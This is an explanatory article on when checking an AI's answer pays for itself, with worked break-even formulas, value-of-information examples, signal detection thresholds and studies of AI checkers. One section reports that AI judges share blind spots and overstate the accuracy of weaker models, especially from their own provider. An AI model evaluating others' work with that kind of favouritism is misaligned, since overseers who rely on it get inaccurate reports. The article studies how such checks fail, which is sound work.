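# When checking an AI's answer is worth the cost: cost-benefit models and the evidence for them

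## What checking an AI answer involves

Checking, or verifying, an AI's answer means spending effort after seeing it to find out whether it is right. This may mean glancing at a total that looks too large, comparing the answer with the source, doing a second calculation or calling someone who knows the field. Each of these takes time, and if the answer was right, the check provides little more than reassurance. Economists and decision theorists have long studied choices in which a person can spend resources to learn something before acting. Their models offer a way to work out when a check is worth doing.

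The question has become practical because AI systems now do work for which a person remains responsible. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) describe how workers in medicine, finance and law, who used to carry out tasks themselves, can now delegate them to an AI while remaining responsible for the results.

### Accept, check or do the task alone

A person who has an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or put it aside and do the task alone. Accepting it takes almost no effort but leaves any error in place. The effort of checking depends on how closely the person looks, and a check can miss errors. Doing the task alone usually takes the most effort, and people make mistakes too.

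Huang and colleagues illustrate their model of these options with a worker who gets a task right 75% of the time alone and an AI that gets it right 65% of the time. If effort does not matter, working alone is therefore better than accepting the AI's answer unchecked. But suppose the worker checks the answer, catches 80% of the AI's errors, and redoes the task from scratch after each catch. The worker then corrects the AI in 21% of cases (35% × 80% × 75%), which raises accuracy from 65% to 86%, higher than either the worker or the AI alone. Checking takes time on every task, and redoing the task takes more time in 28% of cases. The model leaves out the risk that workers reject a correct answer.

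Whether checking an AI's answer takes less effort than doing the task unaided depends on the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give the example of reading comprehension, where verifying the AI's answer requires reading the passage, or an explanation that takes about as much work. That is most of the effort of answering the question unaided. An amount of money with a known source is much easier to check because finding the figure in the source and comparing the two takes seconds.

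Huang and colleagues assume that a checker spends the first minutes on errors that are easy to see, and later effort on slower work such as recomputing a result independently or consulting an expert. In their model, each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before and catches fewer additional errors.

### An analyst and a one-page brief

Suppose an analyst asks an AI for a one-page brief on a company's revenue, margins, debt and growth over the last few years. The draft arrives in seconds and reads well. A colleague will use the brief to prepare a decision, so if it goes out with a wrong figure, people will later have to trace the error, correct the documents that repeat it and explain what happened. Assume that work takes 600 minutes, or ten hours. If the analyst finds the error before sending the brief, fixing it takes 10 minutes. A complete check of every figure against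 the company's accounts also takes 10 minutes.

The models need a few more quantities than these three.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | q | The probability that the AI's answer to a task of this kind is wrong in a way that matters |
| Downstream cost | c | What an uncaught error costs later, to whoever bears it; 600 minutes for the brief |
| Repair cost | R | What it costs to fix an error once a check has found it; 10 minutes for the brief |
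| Checking cost | k | The time and effort that one complete check takes; 10 minutes for the brief |
| Catch rate | s | The probability that a check finds an error that is there |
| False-alarm rate | f | The probability that a check rejects an answer that was right |
| Mean search time | κ (kappa) | The average time it takes to find an error that is there, when the model treats checking as a search |
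| Break-even error rate | q* | The error rate below which checking costs more than it saves; its formula depends on the kind of check |

An escaped error is one that remains in the work at handover. The error rate q counts only errors that matter, such as a misplaced decimal point but not a misplaced comma in the brief. It also depends on the kind of task. An AI that copies revenue figures almost perfectly may be much worse at working out a debt ratio, and an analyst who uses a single q for both tasks will have the wrong rate for each.

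The harm from an uncaught error often falls on someone other than the person who decides whether to check. The analyst alone spends the ten minutes checking, but the colleague may lose most of the ten hours if an error gets through.

### What information is worth

Checking an AI's answer produces information, and a sensible person would give up no more for that information than it is worth. Its value is how much better they expect to do by deciding with it than without it.

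In an example from the article *The Value of Information in War*, the chance of heavy rain is 10%, and rain will ruin a $500 suit unless its owner buys an umbrella. Going without one means an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, the owner should buy it without further information. With a perfect forecast, the owner would buy it only when rain is coming and would spend $2 on average instead of $20, so the forecast is worth $18.

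The same forecast is worth nothing to someone who always carries an umbrella or has no way of getting one, because it can't change what that person does. A vaguer forecast can also be worthless, even when it is accurate and new. If it moves the chance of rain to either 5% or 15%, the owner buys the umbrella in both cases, because even at 5% the expected loss is $25, which is more than the umbrella's price.

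The analyst is in the same position. Checking the brief cannot improve it if it has to go out in two minutes, with no time for corrections, or if the analyst has already decided to rewrite it from scratch. The check might still affect how the analyst treats the AI's next brief, but a model of a single decision leaves out that separate benefit.

### Where the idea comes from

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the theory in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was responding to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication outside its field. Shannon measured information by probabilities alone. Howard pointed out that, by this measure, losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if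 they are equally likely. A decision maker also needs to know the consequences of each outcome.

Howard's own example was a company bidding for a contract. The company knows neither its own cost (anywhere from 0 to 1, in some unit of money) nor the lowest rival bid (anywhere from 0 to 2). Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either unknown. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by about 0.01. Learning the rival's bid would raise it by about 0.28, 27 times as much, even though the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. The rival's bid is worth more because knowing it lets the company decide whether to win the contract, while knowing its own cost only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money.

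The clairvoyant also sets an upper limit on the value of any real inquiry, which will be slower and less certain. For the analyst's brief, the clairvoyant would say whether there is an error and where. If the brief is faulty and the analyst would otherwise have sent it, this information saves 590 minutes, the 600 that would have been lost downstream minus the 10 needed for repair. If the brief is sound, it saves nothing. The most a check can be worth therefore depends heavily on how often the AI gets such briefs wrong.

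Five years earlier, the economist George Stigler had examined the cost side in *The Economics of Information* (1961), which asks how many sellers a buyer should visit when prices differ and the main cost of searching is time. In his simplest case, half of the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer expects to pay $2.50 after visiting one seller, $2.25 after two and about $2.13 after three, so each extra visit saves half as much as the one before. The buyer should continue until the cost of one more visit equals what it can be expected to save. If each visit costs ten cents, the buyer would stop after the third. Stigler also described goodwill as customers who keep coming back with "no more than occasional verification", a phrase that fits a trusted assistant rather well.

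Psychologists have also studied the mental effort of making decisions. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated ten ways of choosing among several options, from weighing all the information to picking at random. They measured effort by counting each method's elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two numbers. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as weighing all the information and took far less work, though none did well in every situation. When time was short, several shortcuts did better than weighing everything. The researchers' later book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), develops this trade-off between effort and accuracy.

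*A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) also gives some support to measuring effort in minutes. Bettman and colleagues taught people six decision methods and found that a weighted count of the steps predicted fairly well both how long people took and how hard they said the task was. Minutes are still only an approximate measure of effort, because different measures of mental workload do not always agree, as Bettman and colleagues acknowledge. Ten minutes of comparing figures may also take more effort at the end of an analyst's long day than in the morning.

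### Overreliance and over-trust

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Experimenters measure it as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Vasconcelos and colleagues contrast it with underreliance, which means rejecting a correct answer.

A person over-trusts an AI when they believe its error rate is lower than it is. Someone whose belief matches the true rate is calibrated. Overreliance and over-trust often go together, but either can occur without the other. An analyst may know that one brief in twenty contains a serious error and still send the brief unchecked because it is late on a Friday, which risks overreliance without over-trust. Another analyst may believe that errors almost never happen and still check every figure because the firm requires it.

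A high rate of overreliance also doesn't prove that anyone has decided badly. Suppose the AI gets one brief in a thousand wrong, and the analyst knows this and never checks. The analyst accepts every wrong brief, so the overreliance rate is 100%. But checking all thousand briefs would take 10,000 minutes and prevent a single loss of 600.

Researchers disagree about why people so often accept wrong answers from AI. Some attribute it to bias, arguing that people tend to think fast and intuitively unless something makes them slow down, and that the AI's answer acts as an anchor, pulling their later judgement towards it. An explanation attached to the answer may make this worse, because its mere presence raises trust. On this view, the remedy is to interrupt fast thinking, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation.

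Vasconcelos and colleagues instead interpret accepting the answer as a choice that responds to costs and benefits. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking, or of doing the task alone, against what they stand to gain from being right, perhaps without being aware of it. They observe that hardly anyone sends a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would have serious consequences. If that is right, people will check more when checking gets easier or when errors have worse consequences for them. Huang and colleagues go further with a model in which workers have no biases, yet some still delegate more and check less than their employer would want.

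A single observation rarely shows which of the two explanations is right. An analyst who sends an unchecked brief may have been swayed by its confident tone or judged, rightly or wrongly, that checking it was not worth ten minutes. The effect of a compulsory wait also fits both explanations, because the wait breaks a habit and reduces the time saved by accepting an answer quickly. The evidence for each explanation, discussed later, includes experiments in which people worked through mazes with an AI's help while researchers varied the effort of checking and the pay for a correct answer.

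## When a single check pays for itself

Suppose the analyst's ten-minute check always finds an error if the brief contains one. Accepting the brief unchecked costs nothing when it is right and c minutes when it is wrong, which comes to qc minutes on average. Checking costs k minutes every time, plus R minutes of repair in the share q of cases where there is something to repair, so k + qR on average. Checking is therefore cheaper when

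k + qR < qc, which rearranges to q > k / (c − R).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate, q*. For the brief it is 10 / (600 − 10), or about 1.7%. If the AI gets more than about one brief in 59 wrong, the analyst should check the brief. Otherwise, the analyst should send it unchecked.

If 5% of a thousand briefs contain an error, sending them all unchecked takes up 30,000 minutes downstream, while checking them all takes 10,000 minutes plus 500 for repairs. If only 1% contain an error, sending them all unchecked takes up 6,000 minutes and checking them all takes 10,100, including repairs. A perfect check is equivalent to consulting Howard's clairvoyant for ten minutes per brief, and at q* the information is worth ten minutes.

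The break-even rate moves a long way when the stakes or the checking cost change.

| Case | c (minutes) | k (minutes) | q* | Roughly one error in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brief | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 59 |
| Errors cost ten times more | 6,000 | 10 | 0.17% | 600 |
| Errors cost ten times less | 60 | 10 | 20% | 5 |
| Checking takes a tenth of the time | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 590 |
| Checking takes ten times as long | 600 | 100 | 17% | 6 |

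An AI with a 1% error rate doesn't need checking on the ordinary brief. It does need checking if the brief feeds a decision where a mistake would waste a hundred hours, or if each figure comes with a page reference that cuts the check to one minute. If an error wastes a tenth as much time, the break-even error rate q* rises almost twelvefold instead of tenfold, because the ten-minute repair is a larger share of a 60-minute loss. If an error wasted only 20 minutes later on, checking would break even only if every brief were wrong.

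When the error rate is close to q*, it hardly matters whether the analyst checks. A check saves the analyst less than two minutes on average at an error rate of 2%, and 49 minutes at 10%.

The derivation assumes that the check catches every error and never rejects a correct figure, that the analyst knows q, and that the same person spends both the ten minutes and the ten hours. Real work rarely meets all of these conditions. A check that misses half the errors saves half as much, an analyst new to a tool can only guess at its error rate, and in the case of the brief, different people spend the ten minutes and the ten hours.

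Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, whose example also uses 600 and 10 minutes, tested a version of the rule on an AI reviewer. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received drafts with nine figures taken from company filings. Its instructions set the time to look up one figure at 3 minutes and the time lost to an uncaught error at ten hours, and did not count repair time, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When truthfully told that 2% of drafts were wrong, the reviewer looked up nothing in three out of four cases. At 5%, where the expected time lost was nearly the same for checking and accepting, it checked every figure in 54% of cases, and at 10% and above it always did. Because the prompt gave the reviewer these times, the result mainly shows that one model can do the calculation, and it is not evidence of how people behave.

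### Putting the AI's answer aside

The analyst could also ignore the draft and write the brief alone. Assume this takes 90 minutes and the analyst makes no mistakes that matter. As long as an error takes ten minutes to repair, working alone is never the best choice, because checking and repairing a draft take at most 20 minutes, even if every draft is wrong.

Working alone becomes attractive when a faulty draft is useless and the analyst has to start again, so that R is also 90 minutes. Checking then takes 10 + 90q minutes on average, including any rework. This is better than accepting the draft unchecked when q is above 10/510, about 2%, and better than working alone when q is below 1 − 10/90, about 89%. Above 89%, too few drafts are usable to justify the time spent checking them.

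A slower check narrows this range from both ends. If the check takes 60 minutes, it is the best option only for error rates between about 12% and 33%. If it takes more than 76.5 minutes, it is never the best option, and the analyst should accept the draft when q is below 15% and write the brief alone when q is above 15%. Reading comprehension comes close to this case.

### Accepting an AI less accurate than oneself

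Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled the case with only those two options, accepting the AI's answer or solving the task oneself. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, restated the model in a slightly more general form. A correct final answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and solving the task costs effort λ whether or not the person gets it right. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI's answer is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right alone. The expected payoffs are:

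- accepting: P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI) β
- solving: P_H γ − (1 − P_H) β − λ

Adding β to both leaves (γ + β) P_AI on one side and (γ + β) P_H − λ on the other. A person who wants the higher payoff therefore accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

The stakes, γ + β, are the total difference between ending up right and ending up wrong. The person accepts the AI's answer even when it is less likely to be right than their own, as long as the difference in probability is no larger than the effort divided by the stakes.

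For the analyst, the effort is 90 minutes and the stakes are 600, so the AI can be up to 15 percentage points less accurate than the analyst and still be worth accepting. If checking is not an option, an analyst who gets 98% of briefs right alone should accept an AI that gets 83% right. Writing 100 briefs by hand would take 9,000 minutes and prevent 15 errors, worth the same 9,000 minutes. The gap is wider in an example from Bansal and colleagues, where a right answer earns one unit, a wrong answer loses one, and solving the task yourself uses up half a unit. Someone who never makes mistakes should then accept any answer with at least a 75% chance of being right.

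The gap narrows as the stakes rise. It would be 1.5 points if an error in the brief wasted 6,000 minutes, and it disappears only if the effort takes no time. If an error wasted only 60 minutes, spending 90 minutes on the brief could never be worthwhile, however bad the AI.

Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives that produces overreliance even in rational people with full information. They propose paying a bonus for correct answers that people reach on their own. If the 90 minutes and the 600 minutes are the true costs to everyone involved, accepting the weaker AI is the right decision, and forcing the analyst to work alone would waste time. Accepting it is a problem when the person's reward understates the harm an error does to others, or when an employer values accuracy more than the time it takes.

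### Checking only the riskier answers

Both rules apply to each answer separately, so an analyst who can tell riskier briefs from safer ones can check only those worth checking.

Suppose the AI rates its confidence in each of a thousand briefs. It rates 800 as high-confidence and 200 as low-confidence. Errors appear in 0.5% of the high-confidence briefs and 13% of the low-confidence ones, for 30 errors in all. If a check and a repair each still take ten minutes, the three possible policies compare as follows.

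| Policy | Briefs checked | Errors that escape | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 30 | 18,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 10,300 |
| Check only low-confidence briefs | 200 | 4 | 4,660 |

Going by the average error rate, the analyst would check every brief, since 3% is above the break-even rate of 1.7%. Checking selectively takes less than half as much time. It misses four errors, but catching them would mean checking 800 more briefs, which would take 8,000 minutes and save 2,360.

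An average error rate can also hide work that needs checking. If 1% of briefs contain an error, an analyst who looks only at the average checks none of them. But if all the errors fall in one tenth of the briefs, perhaps those that include a debt ratio, that tenth has a 10% error rate. Checking those briefs takes 1,100 minutes, while accepting every brief unchecked loses 6,000.

Even an accurate signal is useless if it doesn't change which briefs the analyst should check. For example, if it sorts the briefs into groups with error rates of 2.5% and 5%, both rates are above q*, so the analyst should still check every brief.

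Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much checking such signals can save. He tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When the AI gave only its answers, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any. When it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the reviewer could skip the more confident answers and check only 49% of the output. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would have to. The error rate after review stayed below his limit of 1% in 17 of the 20 set-ups he tested. But his limit caps the average error rate in the finished work, whereas the break-even rule compares each answer's own risk with the cost of checking it, so the two can recommend different amounts of checking.

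The AI's stated confidence did not always indicate whether an answer was right. When the AI summarised long filings, a correct statement had higher confidence than an incorrect one only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The type of task was sometimes a better guide. The models made no errors when copying fields from fund documents but got only about 80% of answers right when reconciling account balances. Ahuja generated most of the test documents with a program so that he knew the exact answers, and he warns that real documents are messier.

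Because people can decide answer by answer whether to rely on an AI, Bansal and colleagues also argued that an AI that is less accurate overall but confidently right more often could be the better partner. If a person accepts confident answers and solves the rest alone, the AI's accuracy matters only on the answers the person accepts. To test this, they trained small prediction models to maximise the joint payoff instead of accuracy, on tasks such as assessing credit risk and predicting deaths in hospital. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, the joint payoff rose even though accuracy fell from about 86% to 69%. On the four real datasets, the expected payoff calculated from the models' own probabilities mostly rose, but the payoff from the actual decisions fell on all four. The argument is sound given its assumptions, but these experiments give little reason to think the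 training method works on real data.

### How checking time limits the time AI can save

If a person checks every answer, the time saved cannot exceed the time it takes to do the task minus the time it takes to check the answer. The best evidence on these two times comes from GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI created to compare AI models with experts. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 404 minutes for an expert to do the task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt.

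Their model matches the analyst's choice in the case where a faulty draft is useless. An expert reviews a draft from the AI and does the whole task alone if it is not good enough. The review takes 109 minutes, and the task takes 404 minutes without AI. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster than an expert, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises the speedup to 1.39. With GPT-4o, an older model whose drafts won 12.5% of the time, the expert works at 0.87 times the unaided speed. Reviewing first saves time only if fewer than about 73% of drafts fail, because 1 − 109/404 is 0.73.

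Lijo points out that if an expert reviews every draft, even a perfect AI with GPT-5's drafting time could not achieve a speedup above 404/113.5, or about 3.6, and that instant drafts would raise the limit only to 3.7. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job one cannot speed up limits the speed of the whole. He also questions the assumption that an expert must redo every losing draft from scratch. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. If repairing a draft can take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, the true speedup is between 1.12 and 3.6.

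Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model's work beats or ties with the expert's on 84.9% of tasks. This is a looser standard than the 39%, which counts only wins. If all the drafts that won or tied were acceptable and nothing else changed, the speedup would be about 2.3. Making every draft acceptable would raise it to 3.6, while halving the review time instead would raise it to 3.4 with no improvement in the drafts.

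GDPval's times are rough. Experts reported how long the tasks took them, though other experts reviewed the figures. The 109 minutes are how long graders took to judge the work, and a colleague checking it before use might take more or less time. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of disastrous mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis, which is at most about 2% of all drafts. If catching those were the only purpose of a 109-minute review, the review would save time only if each one took more than about 100 hours to put right, and some would take far longer.

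*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a later study, timed experts who actually used AI on these tasks. They took about 23% less time on average than experts working alone (a speedup of about 1.3), including the time spent writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Different people worked in the two conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The faster work does not seem to have been worse. When an AI judge compared the experts' work with the output of another model, GLM 5.2, it rated the model's output as equal or better about half as often for assisted experts as for unassisted ones.

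## Checks that miss errors or reject correct answers

The break-even rule so far assumes a perfect check, but real checks can miss errors or reject correct answers. For example, an analyst may overlook a misplaced digit, or reject a correct figure after looking up the wrong year in the accounts.

If the check has catch rate s and false-alarm rate f, and each false alarm costs the analyst F minutes of hunting for a mistake that doesn't exist, the average cost of checking is

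k + qsR + q(1 − s)c + (1 − q)fF.

The terms are the check itself, the repair of errors it finds, the downstream cost of errors it misses, and the time lost to false alarms. Accepting the brief unchecked still costs qc, so checking is cheaper when the error rate is above

q* = (k + fF) / (s(c − R) + fF).

Suppose the check catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct briefs, and each false alarm wastes an hour. The break-even error rate is then 13/416, or about 3.1%, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI gets more than one brief in 32 wrong. With the perfect check, the break-even rate is 1.7%, or one in 59.

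| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | q* | Minutes saved per brief at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 49 |
| 70% | 0% | 2.4% | 31 |
| 70% | 5% | 3.1% | 29 |
| 70% | 20% | 5.2% | 21 |
| 30% | 5% | 7.2% | 5 |

A catch rate often combines two steps, noticing an error and correcting it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in an American food-aid programme. An AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and a human reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors among the flags, so only 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. Reviewers also spend time on failed corrections and on false flags, which make up one flag in five. With AI-guided review alone, 21 jurisdictions would reach the study's target if reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, but only 17 would if reviewers corrected 60% of them.

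### What a pass is worth

If 100 of 1,000 briefs are wrong, a check that catches 70% of the wrong briefs and rejects 5% of the correct ones will reject 70 wrong briefs and 45 correct ones. It will pass the other 885, of which 30 are wrong, so a brief that passes still has a 3.4% chance of being wrong.

A pass multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − s)/(1 − f), about 0.32 here, and a rejection multiplies them by s/f, or 14. The chance that a passed brief is wrong therefore also depends on the error rate before checking. If half of all briefs were wrong, 24% of those that passed would still be wrong.

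A check's rejections become less reliable as errors become rarer, even if its catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. At a 10% error rate, 61% of the rejected briefs are wrong. At a 2% error rate, the check rejects 14 wrong briefs and 49 correct ones, so most of its rejections are mistaken.

The catch rate also depends on how long the analyst looks. In Yin, Su and Li's model (*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, 2026), it rises with the checker's effort. Models of how long to keep checking cover this relationship in more detail.

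### When a check is worth nothing

A check, like the vague weather forecast, has no value if its verdict can't change what the analyst does. This can happen when errors are very rare. If five briefs in a thousand are wrong, the 70% check rejects three or four of them, along with about 50 correct ones. Following up on the rejections saves about 2,100 minutes but wastes about 3,000 on false alarms, so the analyst is better off ignoring them. The check is then worthless even if it takes no time. Setting k to zero in the formula shows that this happens when the error rate is below about 0.7%.

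The check's verdict can also make no difference when errors are very common. In the earlier case where a faulty draft is useless and writing the brief alone takes 90 minutes, the analyst should accept a draft only if its chance of being wrong is below 15%. If the AI gets 40% of drafts wrong, a draft that passes the check is still wrong about 17% of the time, so the analyst should write the brief alone whatever the verdict. With this check, the same is true for any error rate above about 36%.

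A check is also worthless if it does no better than chance, which means that s equals f. If a checker rejects 70% of the faulty briefs and 70% of the correct ones, a brief that passes is exactly as likely to be wrong as it was before the check. The catch rate therefore can't show whether a check is useful without the false-alarm rate.

### How suspicious a checker should be

A stricter analyst tends to catch more errors but also reject more correct figures. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a faint signal from background noise, separates a checker's strictness from their ability to tell good work from bad. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied the theory to automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point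 out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures work for a person, a machine or the two together.

The theory assumes that each brief gives the checker some impression of how wrong it is. Faulty briefs look worse on average, but some correct briefs look worse than some faulty ones. The checker's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the point beyond which the checker rejects a brief. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, a checker who rejects 70% of faulty briefs and 5% of correct ones has a d′ of about 2.2.

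The best place for the line depends on the error rate and on the costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. In the symbols used here, the analyst should reject a brief when the impression it leaves is at least

((1 − q)/q) × F/(c − R)

times as likely to come from a faulty brief as from a correct one. The table shows where that puts a checker with a d′ of 2.2.

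| Error rate | Downstream cost (minutes) | Best catch rate | False-alarm rate that comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 51% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 600 | 70% | 5% |
| 10% | 600 | 87% | 15% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 86% | 14% |

The 70% check is therefore close to ideal for an AI that gets 3% of briefs wrong. At a 10% error rate, the same analyst should be more suspicious and accept three times as many false alarms, which would save almost five more minutes per brief. If errors are a tenth as common but do ten times as much harm, the best threshold hardly changes.

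According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person who checks answers after an automatic monitor needs two thresholds for rejecting an answer, one for when the monitor has raised an alarm and one for when it has not. If the monitor catches 70% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers, and 10% of answers are wrong, the chance of an error is 61% after an alarm and 3.4% without one. Evidence too weak to justify rejecting an answer without an alarm can therefore be enough after one.

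A checker's accuracy can change because it gets better or worse at telling errors from correct answers, or because it changes how much evidence it needs before rejecting an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which treats an AI overseer as a signal detector, notes that these cases call for opposite remedies and can't be distinguished by a single accuracy score. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations changed how much evidence people required before deciding. When the AI instead helped them weigh hypotheses, their threshold stayed close to what it was without AI.

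Changing the threshold for rejecting an answer can't help a checker catch an error if nothing they see reveals it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the cues to a problem are accessible in time and whether the overseer can notice them. If the AI has left a loan out of the company's debt, every figure in the brief may still match its source, and an analyst who only compares figures will find nothing wrong, however suspicious they are.

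### Checkers that share the AI's blind spots

Suppose a second AI model checks the briefs, and it catches 70% of the errors a tester plants in sample briefs. But half of the first AI's real errors come from weaknesses the two models share, such as misreading a certain kind of footnote. The checker catches only 10% of those and 70% of the rest, so it catches 40% of real errors overall. At a 10% error rate, a brief that passes the check is wrong 6.6% of the time, instead of the 3.4% implied by the tester's figure, and the break-even error rate q* rises from 3.1% to 5.4%. An analyst who trusted the tester's figure would run the check at an error rate of 4%, where it costs more than it saves.

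Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

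Some checkers answer the question themselves and compare their answer with the AI's. If such a checker also gets half of the AI's missed questions wrong, and its wrong answers match the AI's 60% of the time, it misses 30% of the AI's errors. If they matched only by chance, it would miss 17%. The checker also rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects. Models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

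More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The votes of n judges with an average correlation ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is 3.5 for these ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often, 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, and their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Some of this overlap may come from mistaken labels, since a wrong label marks every judge that chose correctly as wrong.

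A checker built on a different principle may still share a language model's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They gave three language models the items on which Jev had made its most confident errors across seven sets of graded work. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. On most of these items that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible opinions.

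A second check is also worth less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. At a 10% error rate, a brief that has passed one check that catches 70% of errors is still wrong 3.4% of the time. That is just above the break-even rate of 3.1%, so a second check of the same quality would barely be worth its cost if the two checks missed errors independently. The next table shows what happens if their misses have the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured. Those correlations are for errors of judgement between pairs of answers, so they are only a guide to how often checkers of briefs might miss the same errors.

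| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss | Share of the remaining errors that the repeat check catches | q* for the repeat check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% | 3.1% |
| 0.21 | 13% | 55% | 3.9% |
| 0.56 | 21% | 31% | 7.0% |

At either measured correlation, the analyst should send the brief after one pass. A checker whose errors differ more from the first model's would help, but it also has to be accurate enough. The errors of leading models and small open models were almost unrelated in Hossain and colleagues' tests, with an average correlation of 0.07. But a vote among eleven models of both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among the three leading models alone, because the small models made many more mistakes.

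### A cheap check first

An analyst can use a quick check, rather than the AI's stated confidence, to pick out the doubtful briefs, and then run the full check only on those.

Suppose 3% of a thousand briefs are wrong. A quick check takes one minute, catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct briefs. It flags 27 of the 30 wrong briefs and 194 correct ones. The analyst then gives those 221 the ten-minute check, again assumed to be perfect for simplicity. The quick checks take 1,000 minutes, the full checks 2,210 and the repairs 270, and the three missed errors add 1,800. The total is 5,280 minutes, about half the 10,300 needed to check every brief fully and repair the errors.

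A 20% false-alarm rate is tolerable here because each false alarm adds only a ten-minute full check, though it would be far too high if each took an hour. The quick check should therefore flag briefs more readily than a check whose verdict is final. Missed errors matter much more than false alarms because nobody looks at those briefs again. If the quick check tends to miss the same errors as the AI and catches only 60% of them, 12 errors escape and the total rises to 10,500 minutes. The analyst would then do better to skip the quick check and fully check every brief.

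The idea of passing doubtful cases on goes back to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters, according to *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025). In the paper's system, a small model answers first, a larger one takes over when confidence is low, and a human expert decides when the models remain uncertain. The system sets its confidence cut-offs to minimise the probability of an uncaught error plus the weighted costs of computing and consulting the expert. On science and medical questions, it was more accurate than a single model in most cases and cost less.

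Rao and Callison-Burch found that using a cheap judge before an expensive one mainly saves money. They let Jev judge first and passed its less confident verdicts to a language model. On seven of nine sets of graded work, this matched the best language model at less than half its cost. But it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight. Adding a cheap judge can improve accuracy only where it is right and the expensive one is wrong, and there were few such cases. The errors that Jev and the language models shared were also most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, which are not checked again.

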